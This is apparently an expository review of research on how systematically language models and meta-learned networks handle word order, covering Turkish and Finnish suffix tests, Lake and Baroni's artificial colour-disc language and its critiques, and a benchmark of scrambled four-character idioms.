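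The human scores come from few words, especially in Finnish. With 60 words, chance can move a score of 75% by about 11 points in either direction, so the gap of 8.8 points on real Finnish roots may be due to chance. On Finnish words with a real root and one added morpheme, the speakers got 60% of sets entirely right, compared with GPT-4's 76%. The gap of 46.5 points on Turkish nonce roots is much too large to be due to chance.

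Models did worse at building words. In Turkish, GPT-4 built 54.2% of the words correctly with real roots and 43.9% with invented roots, while the speakers built 97.1% and 95.0% correctly. In Finnish, GPT-4 got 44.2% and 34.4% right, and the speakers got 85.0% and 83.3%. No other model got more than 31% right in either language.

### Comparison with the independence baseline

The independence baseline depends on average accuracy, which the study does not report. For words with two suffixes, though, average accuracy can be calculated from the two published scores, macro-F1 and the all-correct score. Each two-suffix set contains one valid and one invalid word. A model that judges both correctly has a macro-F1 of 1 on that set. If it gives the same answer to both, it is right once and scores 1/3, and if it gets both wrong, it scores 0. The share of sets with exactly one right answer is therefore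 three times the difference between macro-F1 and the all-correct score.

On two-suffix Turkish words with real roots, GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 90.9 and an all-correct score of 86.7. It was therefore right exactly once on 3 × 4.2, or 12.6%, of the sets. Adding half of that to 86.7 gives an average accuracy of 93.0%. The baseline is then 0.93 × 0.93, or 86.5%. The same calculation works for the other two-suffix words:

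| GPT-4, two suffixes | Average accuracy (%) | Independence baseline (%) | All-correct score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish, real roots | 93.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| Turkish, nonce roots | 87.0 | 75.7 | 74.7 |
| Finnish, real roots | 91.9 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| Finnish, nonce roots | 83.8 | 70.2 | 68.8 |

GPT-4's scores are all close to its baseline. No model beat its own baseline by more than about one point in either language, and some fell well below it. Gemini got 34.7% of the Turkish nonce pairs entirely right, against a baseline of 44.0%.

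GPT-4's errors suggest that it may have applied some common rule to the two orders rather than judging each separately. Of the 150 two-suffix Turkish words with nonce roots, it judged both orders correctly for about 112, accepted both or rejected both for about 37, and accepted only the invalid order for about one. So when GPT-4 distinguished between the two orders, it almost always preferred the valid one.

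A yes-or-no question therefore mixes two abilities. A model may distinguish the better order from the worse one and still fail because it calls too many or too few words grammatical. Comparing the model's probability of "yes" for the two words could separate these abilities, but the study does not do this.

Longer words have sets of five, and for these the published scores give only a range for average accuracy. On Turkish words with seven suffixes and real roots, GPT-4's accuracy must have been between about 91% and 93%, so the baseline is between 64% and 69%. Its all-correct score was 64.4%. With nonce roots, the baseline is between 39% and 55%, and the score was 43.0%. Here too, GPT-4's rate of single errors is enough to explain its low all-correct score.

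### Reluctance to accept invented words

Words with one suffix involve no ordering, so they show how much a model's tendency to answer "yes" affects its score. GPT-4's all-correct score on these words was 88.0% with real Turkish roots and 31.3% with nonce roots. Ismayilzada and colleagues found that in 64% of its errors on the nonce words, the model rejected a valid word. They suggest that the model can use suffix order as a clue in two-suffix words, but with one suffix it has to determine whether the suffix suits the root.

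The number of examples in the prompt had a similar effect. GPT-4 got 2.7% of the Finnish nonce sets entirely right with one example and 50.6% with five. Its macro-F1 with one example was 42.2, barely above the 40.7 for always answering "no". Gemini, also with one example, scored 40.7 and got no set right. If a model rejects nearly every unfamiliar word, its answers don't show whether it knows the correct order.

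GPT-4's tendency to reject nonce roots does not explain the whole gap between real and nonce roots. Without the one-suffix words, its all-correct score in Turkish averages about 75% on real roots and 55% on nonce roots, a drop of 20 points instead of 25. Native speakers average 95% and 97.5% on words of the same lengths. GPT-4's success with a given string of suffixes therefore depended on the root, although the correct order was the same. By the definition used here, its behaviour was not fully systematic, even if the cause was sometimes a tendency to reject the root.

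### Longer words and the orders left out

GPT-4 did worse on longer words in both tasks. The table gives its Turkish results in percent. The number of possible orders assumes all the suffixes are different.

| Suffixes | Possible orders | Words judged per set | All-correct, real roots | All-correct, nonce roots | Built correctly, real roots | Built correctly, nonce roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
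| 1 | 1 | 2 | 88.0 | 31.3 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 86.7 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 86.0 | 57.3 | 66.0 | 55.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 5 | 78.0 | 56.7 | 43.7 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 68.7 | 46.0 | 40.0 | 23.9 |
| 6 | 720 | 5 | 64.7 | 50.7 | 28.0 | 11.6 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 5 | 64.4 | 43.0 | 20.6 | 10.1 |

The speakers scored between 80% and 100% at every length on both tasks. GPT-4's macro-F1 on real roots fell only slightly, from 94.4 for three suffixes to 90.2 for seven, while its all-correct score fell from 86.0% to 64.4%. All of these sets contain five words, so set size does not explain the larger fall. On the longest words, GPT-4 made mistakes in many more of the sets, but usually made fewer mistakes in each.

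GPT-4 put seven different suffixes in the right order about 20% of the time with real roots and 10% with nonce roots. Arranging them at random would succeed once in 5,040 attempts, so GPT-4 had learned a good deal about Turkish suffix order. It still did much worse than the speakers, who got 90% and 80% of the seven-suffix words right, respectively.

For words with four or more suffixes, the test covers only a small part of the possible orders. This sample can miss failures, so the all-correct score overestimates the score on the full set.

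The choice of invalid orders also affects the score, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing them. When they picked four orders at random, GPT-4's all-correct score in Turkish was 89.2% on real roots and 64.7% on nonce roots. When they picked the four orders closest in spelling to the valid word, as they did for the main results, it was 76.6% and 51.4%.

The third way is to avoid invalid words that a model can reject on spelling alone. Turkish normally keeps two vowels from meeting where morphemes join by inserting a letter such as "y" or "s", but rearranging the suffixes mechanically often puts two vowels together, as in "hayallerimdekiiler". GPT-4 misjudged only 1% of the invalid words with adjacent vowels when the root was real and 4% when it was a nonce root, compared with about 8% and 16% of the invalid words without adjacent vowels. When the researchers avoided adjacent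 vowels wherever they could, the all-correct score fell to 70.8% on real roots and 38.7% on nonce roots.

A test of every possible order would include all the orders chosen in each of these ways, so if GPT-4's answers stayed the same, its all-correct score on the full sets could not exceed 70.8% and 38.7%. Even those scores may be partly due to spelling. The final "k" of "-lik" normally becomes "ğ" before a vowel, so "kişilerlikin" breaks a spelling rule as well as the order rule, even though it has no adjacent vowels.

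Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that the true gap between models and people may be even larger than the one they measured. The models' lower scores on harder sets partly support this, but the comparison also needs human scores on those sets, which the study doesn't give.

### Suffix order, context, tokens and written reasoning

In the main experiments, the prompt listed the suffixes in shuffled order. When the researchers listed them in the correct order, a model could build the word by copying them from left to right. GPT-4's score for building Turkish words rose from 54.2% to 73.0% with real roots and from 43.9% to 66.7% with nonce roots. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understood the task but struggled to find the order. Ordering was clearly a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-4 still failed on 27% of the words with real roots and 33% of those with nonce roots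 when it only had to copy, so the task also measures something else.

An analysis of GPT-4's mistakes helps to explain this. Of 178 wrong answers with real Turkish roots, only 31% were ungrammatical. Most were correct Turkish words that broke the instructions, and 67% of the 178 contained morphemes that were not on the list. With nonce roots, 79% of 185 wrong answers were ungrammatical. GPT-4 seems to have favoured familiar words when the root was real. With a nonce root it had no familiar word to use and more often produced an ungrammatical one.

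Listing the suffixes in the correct order helped less with judging words. GPT-4's all-correct score rose from 76.6% to 82.2% on real roots and from 51.4% to 58.3% on nonce roots. With this ordering, the valid word was just the root followed by the listed suffixes, but GPT-4 still made at least one mistake in about two-fifths of the nonce sets.

The models were also tested on sentences with a blank, where they had to build the missing word or judge whether a given word fit. The added context raised GPT-4's score for building Turkish words with real roots from 54.2% to 60.0%, but barely changed its all-correct score for judging them. Smaller models became much worse at judging. On real Turkish roots, the all-correct score fell from 66.8% to 44.8% for the larger Qwen model and from 55.8% to 35.4% for the larger Aya model. Context gives a model more information, but it also makes the question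 more complicated, because a grammatical word can still be wrong for a particular sentence.

Tokenisation, the way a program cuts text into tokens, may also cause failures, because the cuts often fall in the middle of a morpheme. To test this, the researchers cut the correct Turkish words into GPT-4's tokens and asked the model to build the words from those instead of from morphemes. Its score fell from 85.3% to 69.8% on two-suffix words and rose from 20.6% to 25.7% on seven-suffix words. The researchers conclude that tokenisation may not be the main problem. The test covers only one model, real roots and the building task. It also changes the pieces and possibly their number, so the two versions may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

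Later work on tokenisation gives mixed results. Başar and Bisazza (2026), in *A Morphology-Aware Evaluation of Turkish Syntax in Large Language Models*, report that models whose tokens match Turkish morphemes more closely tend to do better on a grammar test. Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026), in *Morphemes Without Borders*, found no such relation in Arabic. GPT-4 split Arabic words into far more pieces than the other models did, yet ranked second of seven at building them.

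When Ismayilzada and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step, with five examples, its all-correct score in Turkish fell from 76.6% to 72.5% on real roots but rose from 51.4% to 61.1% on nonce roots. They describe reasoning as similar to or slightly worse than direct answers. That description leaves out the gain on nonce roots, which matters because those are the roots where a model has to rely most on a rule.

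The reasoning also shows how GPT-4 went wrong. Given the root "hedef" ("target") and shuffled suffixes, it often attached them in the order they were listed. It produced an invalid word at the second step, assigned it a meaning and continued. In another case, it corrected the invalid "kaldırınızdığda" to the valid "kaldırdığınızda" without mentioning the change, then labelled the original word correct. That error would make it fail the whole set, even though it had found the right order.

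Other changes to the set-up mattered less. Neither rewording the instructions nor adding randomness to the choice of tokens made a consistent difference. Giving the instructions in Turkish instead of English raised GPT-4's all-correct score on real roots from 76.6% to 82.1% and left its score on nonce roots almost unchanged. Giving them in Finnish, however, cut the score on Finnish nonce roots from 50.6% to 26.2%, so an all-correct score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

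### Later tests of word-building

All of these figures describe models available in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. There is no known rerun of the Turkish and Finnish test on models from 2025 or 2026, including reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. GPT-4 did better on nonce roots when it wrote out its reasoning, which is a reason to expect reasoning models to do better, but they would need to be tested to confirm it. Researchers still cite the 2024 results as evidence about language models in general, as Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do in *Compositional-ARC*, a study of reasoning about shapes.

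The closest later test is the Arabic study by Alakeel and colleagues. Arabic forms many words by fitting a root of three consonants into a pattern. For example, the root k-t-b, which relates to writing, gives "maktub" ("written"). In one task, models received a word and an unordered set of affixes (pieces that attach to the beginning or end of a word) and had to put them together. GPT-4o succeeded on 91.9% of the words and GPT-4 on 88.5%. The other five models ranged from 17.7% to 69.2%.

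GPT-4's result on the Arabic task is similar to its 85.3% for Turkish words with two suffixes and far above its 20.6% for words with seven. The tasks differ too much for this to show that Arabic is easier or that models have improved. The Arabic task allows only a prefix and a suffix, so it involves much less ordering than a long Turkish word does. Its scoring is also more lenient, because a correct word counts even inside a longer answer. The affix task uses only real words, and the study does not score different orders of the same parts together.

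Alakeel and colleagues had models fit real and nonce roots into Arabic patterns. GPT-4o was right on 96.9% of real roots and 97.0% of nonce ones, and GPT-4 on 94.6% and 92.0%. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, fell from 66.9% on real roots to 20.0% on nonce ones. GPT-4 was much less accurate on nonce roots than on real ones in Turkish, but only slightly less accurate in Arabic. The tasks differ too much to identify the reason, but GPT-4's difficulty in Turkish can't be a general inability to apply a word-formation rule to an invented root.

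*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that models formed plurals of invented words about as reliably as people did, in languages including English, Spanish and Greek. Forming a plural usually means choosing one ending, so this result is weak evidence about whether models can put several endings in the right order.

Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, tested a related skill by having models rework English sentences step by step to follow the grammar of invented languages, including one with Turkish-like features. The models' scores varied widely, and they handled common grammatical patterns better than rare ones. The scoring counts the edits needed to turn the model's sentence into the correct one, and moving a group of words counts as a single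 edit. "The fat rat caught the cat" is therefore only two edits away from "the cat caught the fat rat", so a model gets partial credit even when it reverses who caught whom.

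## An artificial language of words and coloured discs

Real words differ in frequency, spelling and familiarity, and each can affect whether a model gets them right. An experimenter can control all three by inventing a language. Lake and Baroni (2023) did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* to respond to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Every sentence in their language describes a row of coloured discs, and they tested both people and a small neural network on it.

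### How the language works

The language has seven words. Four name colours, and the other three, called function words, control how the colours are arranged. The words had different meanings for different participants. In one version that Lake and Baroni print, "dax" is yellow, "fep" is red, "blicket" is pink and "gazzer" is green. The function words work as follows:

- "Wif" means "thrice". It repeats the colour before it three times, so "blicket wif" is pink pink pink.
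- "Zup" means "surround". It puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "fep zup dax" is red yellow red.
- "Kiki" means "after". It puts whatever follows it first, so "blicket kiki fep" is red pink.

"Thrice" and "surround" apply only to single colour words. "After" can have a longer phrase on either side, and it applies last.

The learner sees 14 study examples with their answers, but no explanation of these rules, and then has to answer ten new queries. "Gazzer" appears in the study examples only by itself, as the word for green. One query is "fep kiki gazzer wif", or "red after green thrice". The learner has to work out from examples with pink and yellow that "wif" triples a colour, and then apply it to green. "After" puts the three green discs before the red one, so the answer is green green green red.

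Word order matters in this language. The study examples "blicket wif kiki fep" and "blicket kiki fep wif" contain the same four words, but the first means red pink pink pink and the second means red red red pink. However, no two of the ten queries are reorderings of each other, so the original experiment doesn't measure whether a learner gets every reordering in a set right. It mainly tests whether a learner can use a new word in positions where the learner has seen only other words.

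### Practice on many small languages

Meta-learning means training a network on many learning tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Lake and Baroni call their version meta-learning for compositionality, or MLC. A program generated 100,000 small languages, called episodes, each with four colour words, three function words and random rules. In one episode, "A lug B" might mean B A B A A. A word could name a colour in one episode and be a function word in the next, so memorising its meaning did not help.

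In each episode, the network received the study examples and a query as one string and had to produce the right row of discs. It also had to repeat the answers to the study examples, which Lake and Baroni found important for successful training. After training, the weights stayed fixed, so the network had to work out any new language from the examples in its input, much as a large language model follows examples in a prompt.

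The network was a standard transformer, the type behind today's language models, but had only about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni kept the test language's combination of three rules out of training, even with other words and colours. Each rule could still appear in other combinations.

Lake and Baroni trained several versions. The main one learned from correct answers 80% of the time and from deliberately wrong, human-like answers the other 20%, because they also wanted to model people's mistakes. An "algebraic-only" version learned from correct answers alone. The two main critiques tested different versions.

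### What people and networks achieved

Twenty-five people in the United States took the test. They learned the function words one at a time and then saw them combined, and the study examples stayed on the screen during the test. Their answers were exactly right 80.7% of the time. Even someone who knew that an answer had two discs would get it right only 2.8% of the time by guessing at random. On queries that needed six discs, more than in any study example, people were right 72.5% of the time. The results exclude five people who failed attention checks, and answers from anyone who had not mastered the relevant study examples.

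People's mistakes followed patterns. In about a quarter of them, people gave one disc for each word, as if "thrice" were the name of a colour. In others, they kept the colours in the order of the words, even though "after" reverses that order.

The best of ten training runs of the main network answered all ten queries correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. Across runs, Lake and Baroni report an average accuracy of 92.9% for the main version and 93.6% for the algebraic-only version, with standard deviations of eight or nine points. When the best run of the main version sampled answers according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, which is close to the human figure. This is expected of a network trained on about 20% human-like errors.

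Lake and Baroni also trained the same type of network without the practice episodes, using only the 14 study examples. In ten runs, it got none of the queries right. The practice also helped the networks apply some new rules. The best MLC networks were over 99% accurate on 26 rules that had never appeared in training.

Lake and Baroni gave the same task to GPT-4 in 2023. It scored 58% when the study examples and queries were ordered from shortest answer to longest, and 14% when they were in random order.

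Lake and Baroni concluded that a standard network can match or exceed human systematicity if its training rewards combining known parts, and that this answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They also noted that the network does not automatically handle episodes unlike those it was trained on. On SCAN, their earlier benchmark, and another called COGS, MLC networks failed every item that required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures than those in training.

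### A retest with a hundred other queries

Ten queries are a small sample of what the language can express. Goodale and Mascarenhas first circulated their critique in 2023, and the June 2026 version contains a much larger test. They tested the algebraic-only version of Lake and Baroni's own trained network because it performed best. They kept the original study examples, generated 100 random queries with Lake and Baroni's program, and tried each query with every possible assignment of words to colours.

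The network answered 51 of the 100 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some assignments and 25 under none. Its average accuracy was therefore between 51% and 75%, depending on how often it answered those 24 correctly.

The share of queries answered correctly under every assignment is like an all-correct score, with assignments in place of orderings. It is far above the independence baseline, but only because some queries were much easier than others. The network was either always right or always wrong on 76 of the 100 queries, so its success mostly didn't depend on which word meant which colour. It got about a quarter of the queries wrong under every assignment.

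This test is related to reordering but differs from it, because changing the assignment keeps the query's structure and gives its words new meanings. Goodale and Mascarenhas also compared queries that put different colours in the same positions. They write c1 for a colour that the study examples combine with function words, and ch for the held-out colour, which appears only by itself in the examples. Changing "ch surround ch after ch thrice" to "c1 surround ch after ch thrice" replaces a word, so the second query is not a reordering of the first.

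A reordering test would keep one c1 and two ch's and move them around. If c1 is pink and ch is green, and the function words stay in place, there are three orderings:

| Query | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| pink surround green after green thrice | green green green pink green pink |
| green surround pink after green thrice | green green green green pink green |
| green surround green after pink thrice | pink pink pink green green green |

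Goodale and Mascarenhas report detailed results only for the first, so their study does not show how often the network gets all three right.

### One query in detail

The correct answer to "pink surround green after green thrice" depends on how the words are grouped. The rules of the language group them as "pink surround green" and "green thrice". "After" puts the second group first, which gives green green green, then pink green pink. A learner might instead read the query as "pink surround (green after green thrice)", which gives a pink disc at each end and only green discs between them.

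Goodale and Mascarenhas tried 4,320 assignments, first with the study examples in a fixed order and then with the examples shuffled. The network gave four different answers, shown here with pink for c1 and green for ch:

| Network's answer | Examples in fixed order | Examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Three greens, then pink green pink (correct) | 1,993 (46%) | 2,785 (64%) |
| Pink at each end, greens between (other grouping) | 1,045 (24%) | 934 (22%) |
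| Greens, then two pinks | 1,282 (30%) | 598 (14%) |
| Greens, then one pink, then green | 0 | 3 (0.1%) |

If only the first answer counts, the network's accuracy is 46% with the fixed order and 64% with shuffling. If the second also counts, these figures rise to 70% and 86%. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the higher figures as an upper bound on the network's accuracy, but note that the language does not really allow the second grouping.

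The lower figures seem fairer, because the study examples show which grouping is right. One of them, "red surround yellow after pink", has the answer pink red yellow red, while the other grouping would give red pink yellow red. The network had this example in its input every time, so a learner who used all the evidence would not have chosen the second answer. The last two answers don't fit either grouping.

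Goodale and Mascarenhas call this query a minor variation on one that the network got right, "green surround green after green thrice". That comparison is weak, because the answer to the all-green query is six green discs under either grouping, so a network that misplaces colours could still get it right. A better comparison is "green surround red after yellow thrice", another of Lake and Baroni's original queries, which has the same structure and three different colours. The network's reported perfect score includes this query, so its failure on the new one depends on which colours fill the positions.

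Lake privately suggested to Goodale and Mascarenhas that they shuffle the study examples, in case the fixed order was unusually hard. Shuffling raised accuracy by 18 points. But the examples contain the same information in any order, so a fully systematic learner would do equally well whether or not they were shuffled. Goodale and Mascarenhas count the difference as a further failure.

The choice of held-out colour mattered too. The next table gives the percentage of answers to the same query that were correct under the intended grouping.

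| Held-out colour | Examples in fixed order | Examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62 | 73 |
| Blue | 56 | 60 |
| Red | 54 | 76 |
| Purple | 50 | 69 |
| Pink | 38 | 67 |
| Yellow | 16 | 41 |

Chance could move each figure by about four points, so it does not explain the low scores for yellow. Nothing in the language sets yellow apart, and the training program paired words with colours at random. The network still learned something about individual colours that affected how it applied the rules.

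### Repeating a colour once, four times or nine times

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions and adjusted the study examples to match. The network could learn to repeat a colour between two and eight times, though less reliably as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or only once. In those two cases, it could not even reproduce answers given in the study examples.

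The network failed at one and nine discs because every function word in the practice episodes produced between two and eight. At nine, it failed to handle greater length, a problem Lake and Baroni had said their method did not solve. At one, the network had never practised a function word that left its colour unchanged. Length cannot explain this second failure, since the network had practised giving one-disc answers for the colour words themselves.

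The decline between two and eight is harder to interpret. The original queries combine "thrice" with other words, so when it means "six times", two of the ten queries have answers of nine discs, and no answer in training had more than eight. Part of the decline may therefore come from the length of the whole answer rather than from the rule.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. When they left out the rules that produce four discs, the network could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although it had practised producing both fewer and more discs. This fits with Lake and Baroni's success on 26 new rules, because those rules all produced eight discs, a length their network had already practised.

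A later critique, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (November 2026), separates problems of length from problems of combination. It reports that networks failed to combine two structures even when they had practised each one separately. This damages Lake and Baroni's claim more than a failure on long answers would, because they said their networks could combine known parts. The critique leaves open whether more varied practice would remove the failure or only move it elsewhere, and presents that question as a test of the approach in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024).

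### Languages on which the network did badly

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), a research group in Darmstadt, independently tested one of Lake and Baroni's trained networks. They ran it ten times on every query in the 200 validation episodes. On the three worst episodes, it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time.

In the worst episode, the network often treated a word meaning "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The word for "twice" appeared in only one study example, in which a colour followed by both words gave six discs. Several simpler examples showed that the word for "thrice" triples a colour, so a learner could work out that the other word doubles the result.

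These are the worst 3 of 200 episodes, and Lake and Baroni report an average of about 95% on the whole set for a typical run. Woydt and colleagues name the network file they tested, and Lake's guide to the code, *Meta-Learning for Compositionality (MLC) for modeling human behavior*, lists it as the version trained partly on wrong answers, so some mistakes were to be expected. But the deliberate errors in training gave one disc per word or swapped the two arguments of a function word. Neither kind would turn "twice" into "thrice", so Lake and Baroni had not trained this confusion into the network.

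Woydt and colleagues distinguish consistent mistakes from erratic ones. In another episode, the network repeatedly grouped the words around one function word differently from the language's designers, as a learner with a wrong but definite rule would. On one query with a similar structure, the network gave the designers' answer in six of ten attempts and a different answer in the other four. Woydt and colleagues regard this inconsistency as much stronger evidence against systematicity, because no single rule, right or wrong, would produce it.

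They also found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a set of three function rules that had appeared together in training under other names. High scores on those episodes may partly reflect memory of familiar combinations. This objection does not apply to the language used to test people, because Lake and Baroni kept its combination of rules out of training, even under other names.

### Are people any more systematic?

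Lake and Baroni have no known published reply to these critiques. Their original article contains one possible defence, that people are not perfectly systematic either. Participants got about a fifth of the answers wrong, and the main network was meant to reproduce their mistakes as well as their successes, so some failures are acceptable if the standard is human behaviour.

Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that human mistakes are compatible with a systematic ability, because competence, what a person knows, differs from performance, what the person does on a particular occasion. Someone who had a bad experience with a man called Bill might stumble over a sentence about him and still know the grammar perfectly. They add that the network they tested had learned only from correct answers, so it had not been trained to imitate human mistakes.

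A defender of the network could use the same distinction to argue that it, too, has a systematic ability that sometimes fails in use. To make that convincing, the defender would have to identify what interferes, as tiredness or distraction does in people. Nothing comparable obviously explains why the network's accuracy falls to 16% when the held-out colour is yellow.

Nobody has reported testing people on the 100 new queries or on the changed versions of "thrice", so the size of the gap between people and the network on these queries is unknown. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail as the network did, and it is hard to imagine a person who can learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times". The comparison is also uneven because the network had practised on 100,000 similar languages, whereas people did the task without such practice.

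Other research supports the more general claim that practice can produce this kind of ability. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained on related tasks reproduced people's ability, seen in a different experiment, to combine familiar parts. The network used examples in its input to do this, and ordinary training of the weights failed in the same setting. Large language models also showed this ability without special training for it.

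### Explaining a success

The failures on particular queries, colours, lengths and episodes all concern the network's behaviour, and a better-trained network might overcome them. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Lake and Baroni never show how their training guarantees systematic behaviour. This objection is about explanation, and it would remain even if the network never made a mistake.

Woydt and colleagues set a slightly different standard. They think a single systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. MLC comes closer to meeting this standard than ordinary training, since an average run got more than nine in ten of the original queries right. But the differences between runs and the failures on other queries show that it is not yet reliable.

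Lake and Baroni offer a partial explanation, which is that the networks become systematic because they train on thousands of practice tasks that reward it. Pavlick, Frank and colleagues at Brown University see promise in this idea and suggest that meta-learning may help to settle whether neural networks can explain compositionality. But Lake and Baroni chose practice languages whose rules apply equally to every colour. If they had chosen languages in which "surround" worked for pink but not for green, the same method would presumably have produced a network with that gap. Their explanation therefore leaves open why a learner's experience should be systematic. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may improve through practice at learning and combining words, but they do not claim that children learn from thousands of artificial grammars.

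A different kind of explanation describes what a trained network does internally. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) trained a smaller transformer on a simpler version of the task, in which each query used one function word and the answer had at most five discs. The network was right on 94% of new episodes. The researchers then looked for its circuit, the set of internal components that together produce the answer.

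In their main example, A is red, B is blue and D is pink. A study example shows that "B S D" gives pink blue pink, and the query is "A S B". The circuit works in three steps:

1. It links each disc in the study example to the position of the word it came from. Pink came from D, the third word, and blue came from B, the first. The pattern is therefore third, first, third.
2. It links the colours in the query to their positions. A is the first word, so red goes with "first". B is the third word, so blue goes with "third".
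3. It follows the pattern with the new colours, which gives blue red blue.

The pattern contains only positions, so it works for any colours. It also works for the reordered query "B S A", where blue goes with "first", red goes with "third", and the answer becomes red blue red. If the network relies on this circuit, its success on the two orderings has a common cause, which is evidence of representational systematicity, at least within the simplified task.

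To check that the network used the positions, Tang and colleagues swapped its internal position information for A and B and left the query unchanged. The component that selects the next disc shifted from red to blue, as predicted. Random changes to the position information did not cause this shift. The swap reduced the network's accuracy from 94% to 76%, and accuracy did not fall further because other components did some of the same work. Tang and colleagues also found a similar circuit in a second network with a different structure, trained on functions with up to five arguments.

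The circuit works only when the function word comes second. When Tang and colleagues moved it to the front, changing "A S B" to "S A B", accuracy dropped to chance. The network always treated the second word as the function word, because function words had appeared only there in training. It had learned a general rule for swapping the colours on either side of the function word, but not for recognising the function word itself. Goodale and Mascarenhas, and Woydt and colleagues, tested larger networks that had to combine several function words in one query. Tang and colleagues did not trace how a network does that, so their circuit does not explain why those networks failed on some combinations.

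## Tests that shuffle phrases, sentences and word lists

Researchers have also tested models on many orders of ordinary words, using different tasks. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled fixed expressions and scored models on whether they restored the usual order. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) gave models four words and asked for a sentence that used them in a set order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled sentences into nonsense and checked whether models detected the change.

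### Restoring a scrambled expression

A scrambled sentence often has several valid orders, which makes it hard to score a model's attempt to restore it. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by using fixed four-character expressions, which are common in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. One Chinese example, made up of the characters for "draw", "snake", "add" and "feet", means to make matters worse by doing something unnecessary. Language experts removed any expression with more than one accepted order, and any whose characters could form another established expression. The resulting test, OrderProbe, has 3,543 expressions.

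Four characters can be arranged in 24 orders, so each expression has 23 wrong orders, which makes 81,489 inputs in all. The right answer for all 23 is the expression's usual order. The main score, recovery, is the share of inputs for which the model produces exactly that order. Choosing an order at random would succeed about 4% of the time.

Kang and colleagues tested twelve models between October 2025 and January 2026. The table shows the recovery percentage for six of them and the average for all twelve.

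| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Three solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.1 | 62.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-3-VLThink | 30.9 | 48.4 | 61.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 41.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 37.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 31.1 | 31.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 15.8 | 12.6 | 39.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 21.0 | 31.2 | 36.8 |

Reasoning helped DeepSeek-V3.2 most, but the prompts also gave different instructions. The printed prompt for direct answers contains only an instruction to explain the expression's meaning in one line. The reasoning prompt adds an instruction to work out the likely order of the characters, and the solved examples show how. When Kang and colleagues asked only for the restored expression, on a sample of 200 inputs, recovery was 43.5%. Part of DeepSeek's rise from 20% to 62% may therefore come from clearer instructions.

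Orders that kept no two neighbouring characters together were the hardest. For the expression "draw snake add feet", the order "add feet draw snake" keeps two of the original pairs, "draw snake" and "add feet", while "snake feet draw add" keeps none. When a model could explain an expression well in its usual order, Kang and colleagues found that recovery was 40.2% for orders that kept two pairs, 28.8% for one pair and 18.4% for none. In the remaining cases, the figures were 13.1%, 7.6% and 4.8%.

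Each comparison uses the same models and expressions, so familiarity with the expression does not explain the decline. The four characters also identify the expression equally well in any order, so a model that first looked up which expression contained them would do as well on "snake feet draw add" as on "add feet draw snake".

Models do better on familiar expressions, restoring the correct order of 30.2% of common ones on average and 9.9% of rare ones. Kang and colleagues also invented expressions that appear in no dictionary and gave each a correct order based on its intended meaning. Models restored 16.8% of these, compared with 30.4% of real expressions. The lower score suggests that models rely partly on having memorized particular expressions, although the correct order of an invented one may also be less obvious.

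### Stable answers that are wrong

OrderProbe also includes a measure of structural consistency, which is about the model's explanation of the expression and not the order it restores. A program gives each explanation a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches the accepted meaning. The consistency measure compares these scores across all the scrambled orders of one expression. If E is the average gap between each score and the best one, and R is the largest gap, then:

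structural consistency = (1 − E) × (1 − R)

Suppose a model's explanations score 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 on four orders. The best score is 0.8, so the gaps are 0, 0, 0 and 0.4. E is 0.1 and R is 0.4, so the model's consistency is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A model that scores 0.2 on all four orders has no gaps, so its consistency is 1, the highest possible value, even though every explanation is poor.

The Korean results show the same problem. The table shows the average of the twelve models' direct answers and the recovery rate of people who worked on a sample of the same inputs.

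| Script | Models' recovery (%) | People's recovery (%) | Accuracy of models' explanations | Structural consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 25.2 | 88.6 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Traditional Chinese | 20.3 | 84.1 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Japanese | 19.7 | 72.8 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Korean | 5.7 | 46.5 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The models were most consistent in Korean, where their recovery was barely above chance and their explanations were worst. A Chinese character usually has a meaning of its own, but a written Korean syllable often gives little clue to the meaning of the expression. Kang and colleagues suggest that the models therefore gave vague explanations that changed little from one order to the next.

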